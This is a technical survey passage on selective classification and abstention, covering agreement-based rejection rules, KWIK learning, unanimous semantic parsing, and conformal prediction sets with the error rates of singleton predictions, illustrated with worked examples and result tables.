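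Standard algorithms can test separability quickly, and the program needs only two tests per input. The agreement region can also improve other abstention rules, because the classifier can safely label inputs inside the region that a confidence threshold would reject. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that this change improved the risk-coverage curve of the most common rule for linear classifiers, which rejects inputs close to the dividing line.

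### When no hypothesis is perfect

Rabanser and Papernot call it idealised to assume noiseless data and a true predictor inside the class. In practice, a single mislabelled example can remove the best hypothesis from the version space, or leave the version space empty. El-Yaniv and Wiener extended the rule to such cases in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) and strengthened the result in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015).

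The extended rule keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest in the class, and answers only where all of these agree. For a class of VC dimension *d*, "close" means within

4 √[(2*d* ln(2e*m*/*d*) + ln(8/δ)) / *m*].

This allowance is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the hypothesis with the lowest true error in the class is kept. If so, by the earlier argument, the rule agrees with that hypothesis wherever it answers.

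That guarantee is weaker than the original in two ways. Matching the best hypothesis does not mean zero error, because the best hypothesis can itself be wrong. The guarantee can also fail if the training sample is unlucky, while the original held for every sample. The 2011 version stated an even weaker guarantee, that the error rate on the accepted inputs equals that of the best hypothesis, although its proof already showed that the individual answers match.

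The allowance is also very large. For lines in the plane with δ = 0.05, it is about 0.9 with 1,000 examples and still about 0.11 with 100,000. At 0.9, the rule keeps nearly every line, including many that mislabel most of the training data. To show that the acceptance rate eventually rises, Wiener and El-Yaniv also need to assume, roughly, that any hypothesis with nearly the lowest error gives nearly the same answers as the best one. If two hypotheses tie for the lowest error but disagree on a tenth of the inputs, the rule will keep abstaining on that tenth no matter how much data it has.

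Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed this condition and used a smaller allowance when the best hypothesis has a low error rate. Their bound depends on how quickly disagreement shrinks as hypotheses get closer. Weight cut-offs are a favourable case, because cut-offs that each differ from the true one on at most 1% of objects disagree with one another on at most 2%. In such cases the bound on the rejection rate falls quickly at first, then levels off at around the error rate of the best hypothesis, up to logarithmic factors.

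The 2011 work also turned the idea into a practical score. The score is how much the training error rises when a normally trained classifier is retrained and forced to give *x* the opposite label. A small rise means the data barely favour one label over the other, so the classifier should abstain. The score is a noise-tolerant version of the two separability tests. Finding the lowest possible training error is usually too slow, so the experiments approximated it with support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier.

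With 100 training examples from each of six medical datasets, the new score gave a better risk-coverage curve than distance from the dividing line on five datasets and about the same curve on the sixth. On a diabetes dataset, rejecting more cases by the new score steadily lowered the error rate to zero, while rejecting by distance never brought it below 8%. These tests used the score only to rank the cases. With so few examples, the theorem's threshold would have rejected practically everything.

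### Questions that arrive in any order

The acceptance guarantees so far assume that new inputs resemble the training examples. An online framework called "knows what it knows", or KWIK, drops this assumption. In the version defined in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a known class and then asks questions one at a time, in any order. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer, possibly with some noise. It must almost never answer wrongly, and a single limit on how many times it says "I don't know" must hold for every sequence of questions.

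Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, explains the idea with a system that predicts a person's answers to yes-or-no questions. The system has 100 experts, meaning 100 prediction programs, and at least one of them is reliable. In the simplest case, where the experts answer yes or no and one of them is always right, the learner works as follows:

1. Collect the predictions of all the experts that have not yet made a mistake.
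2. If they agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, say "I don't know", find out the person's answer, and remove every expert that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one expert, and the reliable one always stays, so the system can say it at most 99 times. If the experts split evenly each time, about seven are enough to leave only the reliable expert. Over 10,000 questions, the system gives at least 9,901 answers, and all of them are correct. Arbital's version lets the experts give probabilities and accepts predictions that are close enough to each other.

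The limit does not restrict when the disagreements will come. An unreliable expert can match the reliable one for years and then differ on the first question about a new topic. The learner will output "I don't know" at that point, so someone still has to be available to answer.

Some infinite classes also have a small limit. If an order of one bolt, one nut and one washer costs 3, and a bolt alone costs 1, then a nut and a washer must cost 2 together, whatever their separate prices are. A learner that predicts prices this way needs to say "I don't know" only when an order is not a linear combination of earlier ones. With *d* types of item, this happens at most *d* times. If the prices it is given contain random errors, the limit Li and colleagues give grows roughly as *d*³.

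#### Why larger classes are difficult

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show how many "I don't know" answers a learner can need if it may never be wrong. Suppose only one 20-digit binary code opens a lock. A learner that always predicts "this code will fail" makes a single mistake and then knows the code. A learner that may never be wrong must say "I don't know" to every new code until it sees the right one, which can take 1,048,575 questions. Li and colleagues describe a similar gap for rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. With *n* possible conditions, *n* + 1 mistakes are enough to learn the rule, but the number of "I don't know" answers needed to learn it without mistakes can grow exponentially with *n*.

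Even the weight cut-offs become unlearnable in this setting. The adversary can always ask about a weight between the heaviest object known to go in the bin and the lightest known to stay out. If weights can take any value, every answer leaves a gap for the next question, so this never ends. With random inputs, the same class needed abstentions on only 0.2% of them after 1,000 examples. Arbital concludes that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

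Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces how often the learner must say "I don't know". With 100 experts and one permitted mistake, the learner can side with the majority whenever fewer than 10 experts dissent, and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" removes at least 10 experts, and a mistake leaves fewer than 10, so the learner says it at most 20 times instead of 99. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed *k* mistakes can limit these answers to (*k* + 1)|*F*|^(1/(*k*+1)), where |*F*| is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, the limit is 999,999 with no mistakes, 2,000 with one and 300 with two. Their general method must track every hypothesis, so it is slow for large classes.

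Another way to avoid this problem is to let the adversary control only some of the inputs. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) obtains such guarantees for linear classifiers and some neural networks, but must allow some errors.

### Forced labels in a neural network

The version space of a whole neural network is far too large to search. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies the agreement rule only to the last part of the network, called the "head". A fixed encoder turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, which the head uses to score each class. Given a fixed collection of unlabelled images, the method obtains labels for a few and tries to work out which other labels these determine.

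The calculation uses the margin of each class, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The head predicts the class with a positive margin. The method assumes a Lipschitz condition, under which a margin can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between two points. It also uses the trained head to set a minimum margin for the correct class at each labelled image. The version space contains every head that satisfies both constraints.

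Suppose *L* is 4 and a labelled cat has a margin of at least 2. At an unlabelled image 0.3 units away, the margin for "cat" is at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8. The margin of every other class is at most −2 at the labelled cat, so it is at most −0.8 at the new image. Every head in the version space therefore predicts "cat" there. At a distance of 0.6, the lower bound for "cat" is −0.4 and the upper bound for the other classes is 0.4, so this example alone does not determine the label. With several labelled images, the method uses the tightest lower and upper bounds for each class. It answers if only one class can still have a positive margin, or if the lower bound for one class is above the upper bounds for all the others.

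Khosravani tested the method on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 26,032 photographs of house-number digits from the SVHN collection. The table shows the highest acceptance rate the method reached when 0.5% or 5% of the images had labels. "Best cover" chooses images that have as many others as possible close to them, and "farthest first" repeatedly chooses the image farthest from those already labelled.

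| Images | Choice of labelled images | 0.5% labelled | 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best cover | 80% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Farthest first | 14% | 42% |
| SVHN | Best cover | 78% | 61% |
| SVHN | Random | 68% | 84% |
| SVHN | Farthest first | 34% | 58% |

On CIFAR-10, 50 well-chosen labels were enough to determine the answers for about 8,000 images. But the encoder had already been trained on the separate training images, so 50 labels would not be enough to build such a system from scratch. Khosravani reports that, at the same acceptance rates, the method's errors were competitive with those of confidence thresholds and often lower, but that the thresholds could accept more images.

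The drop from 78% to 61% on SVHN occurs because the experiment trains a new head for each set of labels, and that head determines *L* and the minimum margins. The larger set of labels therefore comes with a different class of hypotheses. If the class were fixed, adding labels could not shrink the agreement region, because it could only rule out hypotheses. The class is also built around whatever the network has learned, so it is not guaranteed to contain the truth.

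Khosravani therefore states that the method certifies agreement within the hypothesis class, and that correctness requires further assumptions, such as a clear separation between the image classes in the encoder's output. All the heads receive an image only as the output of the same encoder. If that encoder recorded texture but not size, it would place the scarf next to the crumpled receipts, and every head in the version space could wrongly agree on the bin.

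## A parser that answers only when all fitting translations agree

A semantic parser translates a person's question into a formal query that a database can run. If someone asks how many painkillers to take, a misreading could be dangerous, so "don't know" would be a better output. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the agreement rule to uncertainty about what a person's words mean. Their parser answers only if every translation scheme that fits its training examples gives the same query, which they call the unanimity principle.

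### Three questions and four mappings

The parser treats a question as a collection of words, and a query as a collection of predicates, the symbols that make up the query. A mapping gives each word zero or more predicates, and the query for a question combines the predicates of all its words. Suppose the training data contain three pairs:

- "cities in Iowa": *city*, *IA*
- "cities in Ohio": *city*, *OH*
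- "area of Iowa": *area*, *IA*

The pairs do not show which word produces which predicate. "Iowa" must produce *IA*, because "cities in Ohio" rules out "cities" and "in", and "Ohio" must produce *OH* for a similar reason. But *city* could come from "cities" or "in", and *area* could come from "area" or "of", so four mappings fit the data.

| Source of *city* | Source of *area* | "area of Ohio" | "cities of Ohio" |
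|---|---|---|---|
| "cities" | "area" | *area*, *OH* | *city*, *OH* |
| "cities" | "of" | *area*, *OH* | *city*, *area*, *OH* |
| "in" | "area" | *area*, *OH* | *OH* |
| "in" | "of" | *area*, *OH* | *area*, *OH* |

All four mappings agree on "area of Ohio", so the parser can answer this new question without knowing whether "area" or "of" carries the meaning. It outputs "don't know" for "cities of Ohio", although any English speaker would find it easy. If the true mapping is one of the four, every answer is correct. As with El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule, no parser that must always be right could answer more questions.

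### Adding and subtracting questions

The query for "area of Ohio" also follows by arithmetic. Take "area of Iowa", subtract "cities in Iowa" and add "cities in Ohio". The words "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel, which leaves "area of Ohio". The same steps on the queries give

{*area*, *IA*} − {*city*, *IA*} + {*city*, *OH*} = {*area*, *OH*}.

To generalise this, write the word counts of each training question as a row of a matrix *S*, and the predicate counts of its query as a row of a matrix *T*. A mapping is then a matrix *M*, and it fits the data if *SM* = *T*. If a new question *x* is a weighted sum of the training questions, *x* = *αS*, then

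*xM* = *αSM* = *αT*

for every *M* that fits, so all fitting mappings give the same query. If *x* is not such a sum, there is a vector *b* with *Sb* = 0 but *xb* ≠ 0. Adding *b* to a column of *M* changes the query for *x* and leaves every training query as it was, so the fitting mappings disagree. The agreement region is therefore exactly the row space of *S*, the set of all weighted sums of its rows. The learner that priced orders of bolts, nuts and washers used the same test.

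This result lets *M* contain any real numbers, although no word produces a fractional or negative number of predicates. Restricting *M* to whole numbers from zero up requires solving two integer programs for every new question, which can be very slow. Allowing fractions makes the test much faster, and also allowing negative numbers reduces it to the row-space test. Each relaxation adds mappings that must agree, so the parser may answer fewer questions, but its answers stay correct because the true mapping is still among them.

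The linear version can abstain even when all four mappings in the table agree. All four translate "Ohio" as *OH*, but if counts can be negative, another mapping also fits the data: "Ohio" produces *OH* and *city*, "Iowa" produces *IA* and *city*, "area" produces *area* minus *city*, and the other words produce nothing. This mapping still gives the right query for "area of Ohio", but it adds *city* to the query for "Ohio" alone, so the linear version abstains there.

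### Why two mappings are enough

Once fractions are allowed, infinitely many mappings can fit. In the example, "cities" can produce a share *t* of *city* and "in" the rest, while "area" can produce a share *u* of *area* and "of" the rest. If counts cannot be negative, the fitting mappings form a square, with *t* and *u* each between 0 and 1.

Khani and colleagues check only two of the fitting translations. They choose *M*₁ in the interior of the set, such as *t* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, and pick *M*₂ at random from a small ball around it, such as *t* = 0.58 and *u* = 0.43. For "cities of Ohio", *M*₁ gives 0.5 of *city* and *M*₂ gives 0.58, so the parser abstains. For "area of Ohio", both give *u* + (1 − *u*) = 1 of *area*, and so does every other point in the square.

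The test would fail only if *M*₁ and *M*₂ agreed by accident on a question on which the other mappings disagree. For the one-word question "cities", *M*₂ would have to land exactly on the line *t* = 0.5, which has zero probability for a random point in the ball. In general, the mappings that match *M*₁ on a disputed question form a slice with fewer dimensions than the whole set. The parser can therefore choose one pair during training and use it for any finite list of later questions.

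An arbitrary pair of mappings would not be enough. The mappings in the first two rows of the table agree that "cities" produces *city*, but those in the last two rows do not.

### Adversarial inputs and corrupted outputs

Khani and colleagues first tested the parser on artificial data, with 50 words, 20 predicates, 120 training examples and 50 test examples. They measured precision, the share of answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all questions that the parser answers correctly. At 100% precision, recall equals the acceptance rate. The whole-number version and both relaxations had 100% precision at every training size. All three reached 100% recall with enough data, though the relaxations needed more.

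To imitate an adversary, the researchers drew many random subsets of the training data and selected the one that most favoured the agreement rule over an ordinary parser. The ordinary parser fitted a single mapping by least squares and abstained when its output was too far from whole numbers. On that subset, its precision was below 100% at every abstention threshold. The researchers also selected the subset least favourable to the agreement rule, and the rule's precision was still 100%.

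An adversary can also corrupt the training queries by adding or deleting predicates. If there are at most *k* such changes, the parser can keep every mapping that fits the data to within *k* changes. The true mapping is always one of these, so the guarantee still holds, but more mappings remain and the parser answers less often. In the experiment, precision stayed at 100% and recall fell as the number of changes grew. This method needs whole numbers because, with fractions, tiny adjustments to a mapping would usually stay within the limit of *k* changes, and the mappings would never agree exactly. For the linear versions, Khani and colleagues propose first removing any training example that the others do not confirm.

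Training data can be ambiguous without being corrupt. For example, someone might label the question "area of Ohio" with the answer 44,825 instead of a query. That number is both Ohio's area in square miles and the zip code of Chatfield, so two different queries fit it. Khani and colleagues describe an extension that keeps both queries as candidates and answers a new question only if both lead to the same answer.

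### Results on GeoQuery

GeoQuery pairs 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states", with formal queries. Khani and colleagues trained the linear version on 600 questions and tested it on the other 280. It gave predicates for 70% of the test questions, all of them correct. For 84% of these, the training data allowed only one way to combine the predicates, so the parser produced full queries for 59% of the test questions, again without an error.

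The best parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, with no guarantee of correctness. On 280 questions, that means about 255 correct queries and 25 wrong ones, with no indication of which are wrong. The agreement parser would give about 165 correct queries and leave 115 questions unanswered. The comparison is rough because the other parsers relied on more hand-designed features. Khani and colleagues suggest using a conventional parser to translate every question and the agreement rule to certify the 59% it can answer.

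The row-space result also shows that labelling a question adds no information if it is a weighted sum of questions already labelled. Skipping such questions gave the same recall with half as many labels.

### New questions and words with two meanings

The theorem, like El-Yaniv and Wiener's, holds under any change in the mix of questions. If people stop asking about cities and start asking about rivers, more questions will fall outside the row space and the parser will output "don't know" more often, but any answer it gives will still follow from the training queries by arithmetic.

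The theorem requires that a word always contribute the same predicates. "Largest" violates this in GeoQuery, where it means *biggest* for a city and *longest* for a river. Suppose the parser has learned the queries for "largest city", "city" and "river". Since "largest river" equals "largest city" minus "city" plus "river", every fitting mapping gives it the same wrong translation, *biggest*, *river*. A training example for "largest river" would reveal the problem by contradicting the other three, but it would look just like a corrupted query, so a parser that removes contradictory examples might remove it.

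Khani and colleagues used pairs of neighbouring words, such as "largest river", instead of single words, so the parser abstains until it has seen the pair. They also merged two predicates and discarded training examples that the best-fitting mapping did not match exactly. Allowing negative numbers in the mapping also helped, because one GeoQuery predicate appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. A mapping can express this only if proper nouns subtract the predicate. Relaxing the constraints can therefore improve the parser as well as speed up the test, because a larger family of mappings is more likely to contain the correct one.

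Even after these changes, Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold for real questions. The theorem therefore cannot explain the 100% precision on GeoQuery, which is an experimental result. With no errors in about 165 full queries, the true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence. Unlike the theorem's guarantee, a measured error rate can also change with the mix of questions, for example if a new topic contains more words like "largest".

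### Translating robot instructions with prediction sets

Modern language models use context, so "largest river" is no longer difficult. But nobody can list all the translation schemes that fit a language model's training data, so the unanimity test is unavailable. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use conformal prediction to obtain a different guarantee. Their system translates robot instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It builds each formula piece by piece:

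1. Ask GPT-4o ten times for the next piece, discard invalid answers, merge synonyms and count how often each answer occurs.
2. Keep every answer whose frequency passes a calibrated cut-off. If only one is left, add it to the formula.
3. If several are left, repeat the process with a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keep only the answers that pass for both models.
4. If there are still several, ask the user to choose. If no correct answer is left, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

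Sundarsingh and colleagues set the cut-off using 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, they record the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct piece at any step. Using the worst step makes the guarantee apply to the whole formula. With a target of 95%, the system translates at least 95% of new instructions correctly on average, provided that the instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration set and users choose the correct piece whenever it is offered.

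The table shows results for familiar delivery and transport tasks and for new kinds of task, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring. "User asked" is the share of instructions for which the user had to help at least once.

| Target | Familiar tasks: correct | User asked | New tasks: correct | User asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
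| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the success rates were close to their targets. In a separate comparison, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer had a success rate of only 87.4%. The second model mainly reduced how often the system needed the user's help. Without it, the system needed help on 30% to 36.5% of familiar instructions.

### Comparing the two guarantees

The unanimity theorem guarantees that every answer is correct, whatever people ask, but only if the family of mappings contains the true one. It does not guarantee that the parser will answer often. The conformal guarantee requires no such family and holds for any language model, but it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average rather than for each instruction, and it applies only to instructions like those used for calibration.

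The two methods also respond differently to new topics. With a correct family, the unanimity parser abstains more and makes no errors. When ConformalNL2LTL, with a 99% target, was given new tasks, its failure rate rose from 0.8% to 15.5%, while the share of instructions on which it asked the user for help rose only from 4% to 6%. Most errors occurred because the correct piece was missing from the prediction sets, so the system could be left with a single wrong answer and would not ask for help.

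Repeated answers from a language model can agree and still be wrong. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate instructions into another temporal logic five times each. When the translations of an instruction agreed, 37.5% were still incorrect, compared with 77.8% when they did not. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the benchmark gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar check that uses several different models. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, customers set the share of models that must agree on a translation. If too few agree, the service labels the text ambiguous and returns up to two competing readings. Such agreement is a confidence score with an adjustable threshold and does not guarantee that the translation is correct.

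### Whose meaning counts as correct

Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss an instruction to avoid one region until the robot reaches a certain street, "while delivering" a pass to an office. This could mean that the robot may deliver the pass at any time, or only after it reaches the street. They chose the first reading as correct for their data. Sundarsingh and colleagues treat a difference between how the eventual user and the person who supplied the calibration formulas read such instructions as a distribution shift, which can reduce the success rate. The guarantee therefore covers the reading of the person who supplied the formulas. The unanimity parser has the same limitation, because its "true mapping" reflects how the people who wrote the training queries understood the words.

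Another approach is to list the possible readings. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use a hand-built grammar of English to derive the logical readings of a sentence, and accept a language model's translation if it is equivalent to any of them. "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, and their system accepts either formula. A parser that followed the unanimity principle would abstain on this sentence. When Clark and Katz used the system to filter translations for automated reasoning, every answer it gave on three benchmarks was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions. In separate tests on individual translations, it occasionally accepted a formula that differed from the reference, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P", a reading that the grammar allows but that speakers rarely intend.

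## Conformal prediction sets and the error rate of singletons

When exactly one answer passed its cut-off, ConformalNL2LTL extended the formula without asking. Many other systems built on conformal prediction also act on such singletons. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all prediction sets, so the singletons alone can be wrong much more often than the chosen error level.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

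Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint probability. For examples *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ, every reordering π and every set of outcomes *A*,

P((*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) ∈ *A*) = P((*Z*π₍₁₎, …, *Z*π₍ₙ₎) ∈ *A*).

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If a robot works in a house for a year and then moves to a workshop, the objects it encounters are not exchangeable, because screws are more likely to appear late in the sequence.

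The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a model, then choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), which is high when label *y* fits input *x* badly. A typical score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to *y*.
2. Take *n* calibration examples that the model has not seen, and compute the score of the correct label for each.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1 for 90% set coverage. Round (*n* + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number *k*, and let the cut-off *q* be the *k*th smallest calibration score. If *k* is larger than *n*, there is no cut-off, and every label passes.
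4. For a new input *x*, output all labels *y* with *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*.

In the desk example, the robot kept every action with a probability of at least 0.25. That cut-off could have come from 19 calibration objects for which the model gave the correct action these probabilities: 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.12. For 90% set coverage, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which gives the cut-off of 0.25. For 95% coverage, *k* is 19 and the cut-off drops to 0.12.

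| Object | Bin / put away / leave | Set at 90% | Set at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple core | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | bin | bin |
| Crumpled receipt | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | bin, put away | bin, put away |
| Bolted-down lamp | 0.01 / 0.14 / 0.85 | leave | put away, leave |
| Dirty mug | 0.02 / 0.93 / 0.05 | put away | put away |
| Library book | 0.17 / 0.60 / 0.23 | put away | all three |
| Open notebook | 0.01 / 0.45 / 0.54 | put away, leave | put away, leave |

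Raising the target from 90% to 95% cuts the number of singletons from four to two. At 99%, *k* would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so every set would contain all three actions.

The guarantee follows from the rank of the new input's score. Training ends before calibration begins, so the new input's correct label gets its score in the same way as the calibration examples do, and the *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The correct label is in the prediction set exactly when this rank is at most *k*, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). Since *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α), set coverage is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

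This argument does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct labels, which loosens the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) presents conformal prediction as a permutation test. For each candidate label, the test checks whether the calibration examples and the new input with that label could plausibly be exchangeable. The prediction set contains the labels that the test does not reject. The paper also uses classical testing theory to rederive a known limit. A method that works for every distribution can guarantee coverage for each individual input only if its sets are uselessly large, so the guarantee has to be marginal or apply to broader groups of cases.

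### One label of one model

A singleton means that exactly one label passed one model's cut-off, but other models or hypotheses may give a different answer. The texture model and the size model from earlier both give the correct action a probability of 0.993 for every familiar object, so calibration on such objects sets the minimum probability at 0.993 for both. Both models then have 100% set coverage on familiar objects, but for the large, crumpled scarf, the texture model outputs {bin} and the size model outputs {put away}.

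A conformal singleton, unlike an answer from El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule, can be wrong even when the hypothesis class contains the truth, so its reliability depends on the error rate among singletons.

### Why 95% set coverage does not make singletons 95% correct

When there are only two labels, a prediction set can be empty, a singleton, or contain both labels. An empty set always misses the correct label, and a set with both labels never does. Let *e* be the share of empty sets, *s* the share of singletons and *r* the error rate among singletons. If the sets miss the correct label at a rate of exactly α, then

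α = *e* + *rs*, so *r* = (α − *e*)/*s*.

With a 5% error level, 40% singletons and no empty sets, the singleton error rate *r* is 0.05/0.40 = 12.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 sets miss the correct label. The 600 sets with both labels always contain the correct one, so all 50 errors fall on the 400 singletons.

Without empty sets, the error rate among singletons is always at least as high as the error level, and it can be much higher. In the preterm birth study mentioned earlier, 27.3% of the sets were singletons and the rest contained both outcomes. If set coverage had been exactly 90%, about 37% of the singletons would have been wrong.

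With three or more labels, a set can contain several labels and still miss the correct one. This leaves fewer errors for the singletons, so the formula becomes an upper bound:

*r* ≤ (α − *e*)/*s* ≤ α/*s*.

If 30 of the 50 misses in the example were in sets with two or more labels, only 20 of the 400 singletons (5%) would be wrong. The bound is still 12.5%, because set coverage does not determine how the misses are distributed between singletons and larger sets. If only 5% of the sets are singletons at a 5% error level, the bound is 100%, so all the singletons could be wrong.

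Singletons for a particular label can be even less reliable than singletons in general. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which, at an error level of 1%, more than 30% of the compounds with the prediction set {active} were not active. A laboratory would choose compounds with this prediction set for further testing.

### Corrected formulas

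In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) set out to correct the several different formulas that earlier papers had used for the error rate of singletons. They prove the two-label formula for an online setting, in which the system learns the correct label after each prediction and breaks ties between scores at random. Each set then misses the correct label with probability exactly α, independently of the others. Two earlier papers had used the same formula for split conformal prediction, where it is only approximately right.

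A system usually calibrates once and then makes many predictions with the same cut-off, but the set-coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 500 calibration examples and a 5% error level, the actual miss rate usually lies between about 3% and 7%, depending on the calibration set. If there are two possible labels, 40% of the sets are singletons and none are empty, every miss is a singleton, so the singleton error rate would be between about 7.5% and 17.5%.

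To allow for this, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a stricter error level,

α̃ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*h*)),

where *h* is the number of calibration examples and δ is the allowed probability of an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets miss at a rate of at most α, so the error rate of the singletons is at most (α − *e*)/*s*. The published version of this bound has α̃ in the numerator, which appears to be a mistake, because the result it relies on limits the miss rate to α.

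With 2,000 calibration examples, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the stricter level is about 2.3%. If 40% of the sets are singletons and none are empty, the bound on the singletons' error rate is 12.5%. The published version of the bound would give 5.7%, which the proof does not support. With fewer than 600 examples, the stricter level would be below zero, so this method could not certify a 5% miss rate.

The formula can also estimate the singleton error rate without new labels. For *n* new cases, the estimate is *n* times the error level, minus the number of empty sets, all divided by the number of singletons. With 1,000 cases, a 5% error level, 10 empty sets and 400 singletons, it is (50 − 10)/400 = 10%. This assumes that the sets actually miss the true label 5% of the time. If a change in the inputs doubled the miss rate but left the set sizes the same, the estimate would still be 10%.

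A system can also calibrate separately for groups it can identify in advance, such as men and women in a test for Alzheimer's disease, and estimate the singleton error rate for each group. This does not work for groups defined by the correct label, such as patients who have the disease, because the correct labels of new cases are unknown.

#### Empty sets and two-label sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a rejection as a sign of novelty when the set is empty, because neither label fits the input well, and as a sign of ambiguity when the set contains both labels, because both fit.

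This interpretation suits the score in one of their experiments, which is the distance from an input to the nearest training example with the same label. An input far from all the examples gets an empty set, and an input close to examples of both labels gets a set containing both. At most about 40% of the predictions in this experiment were singletons, so the system had to reject at least 60% of cases at any error level. Different error levels sometimes gave the same share of singletons. The lower level is then better because fewer of its singletons are wrong.

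The interpretation fits less well when the score is based on the model's probabilities. With two labels and a minimum probability of 0.6, even a familiar input gets an empty set if the model gives the labels similar probabilities, such as 0.55 and 0.45. The scarf is novel but gets a singleton because each model gives one label a high probability.

### Producing more singletons

Conformal methods usually try to keep the average set small. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, instead try to produce as many singletons as possible. Their nonconformity score comes from minimising

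P(more than one label) + λ × (average number of labels)

for a given set coverage. A first label costs λ, a second costs 1 + λ, and each further label costs λ again. The method therefore avoids adding a second label, but once it has added one, further labels are cheap. Compared with methods that minimise average size, it gives more singletons, fewer small sets and slightly more large ones.

When λ is very large, the method becomes the ordinary rule that keeps every label above a minimum probability. When λ is zero, it outputs the top label if its probability is high enough and all the labels otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend a value in between, which they choose on separate data.

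They tested the method on ImageNet photographs, microscope images of kidney cells and the MMLU exam. All results below use a 5% error level. The last column is the error level divided by the share of singletons. Empty sets were too rare to matter.

| Data and model | Version | Singletons | Average set size | Bound on singleton error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Ordinary rule | 53.4% | 2.3 | 9.4% |
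| | Recommended | 63.0% | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| | λ = 0 | 75.1% | 249 | 6.7% |
| Kidney cells, ResNet-50 | Ordinary rule | 21.2% | 2.6 | 23.6% |
| | Recommended | 36.2% | 2.8 | 13.8% |
| | λ = 0 | 43.8% | 4.9 | 11.4% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary rule | 32.5% | 2.4 | 15.4% |
| | Recommended | 41.3% | 2.5 | 12.1% |
| | λ = 0 | 45.6% | 2.6 | 11.0% |

Producing more singletons always lowers the bound, but may raise their actual error rate. The extra singletons come from inputs for which the ordinary rule would have kept a second label, so they are probably harder than the rest. For example, the ordinary rule might produce 534 singletons in 1,000 cases, with 20 errors among them and 30 misses in larger sets. The recommended version might produce 630 singletons, with 40 errors among them and 10 misses in larger sets. Both have 95% set coverage. The bound falls from 9.4% to 7.9%, while the actual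 error rate rises from 3.7% to 6.3%.

Wang and colleagues do not report singleton error rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. One of their results suggests that the ordinary rule's singletons do better than the bound on ImageNet. They grouped the sets by size and found the group whose coverage was furthest from 95%. For the ordinary rule with ResNet-152, the difference was about 20 percentage points. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so that group's coverage must have been about 75%. The bound rules out coverage that low for singletons, so the group must have consisted of larger sets, and some of the misses were therefore in those sets.

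With λ = 0, the bound equals the singletons' actual error rate. A set with all the labels always includes the correct one, so every error falls on a singleton, and on ImageNet about 6.7% of the singletons were wrong. This version is the same as a confidence threshold. Calibration limits the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly to 5%. This share is the quantity in Basu's work, and it differs from selective risk.

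### Bounding the errors among accepted cases

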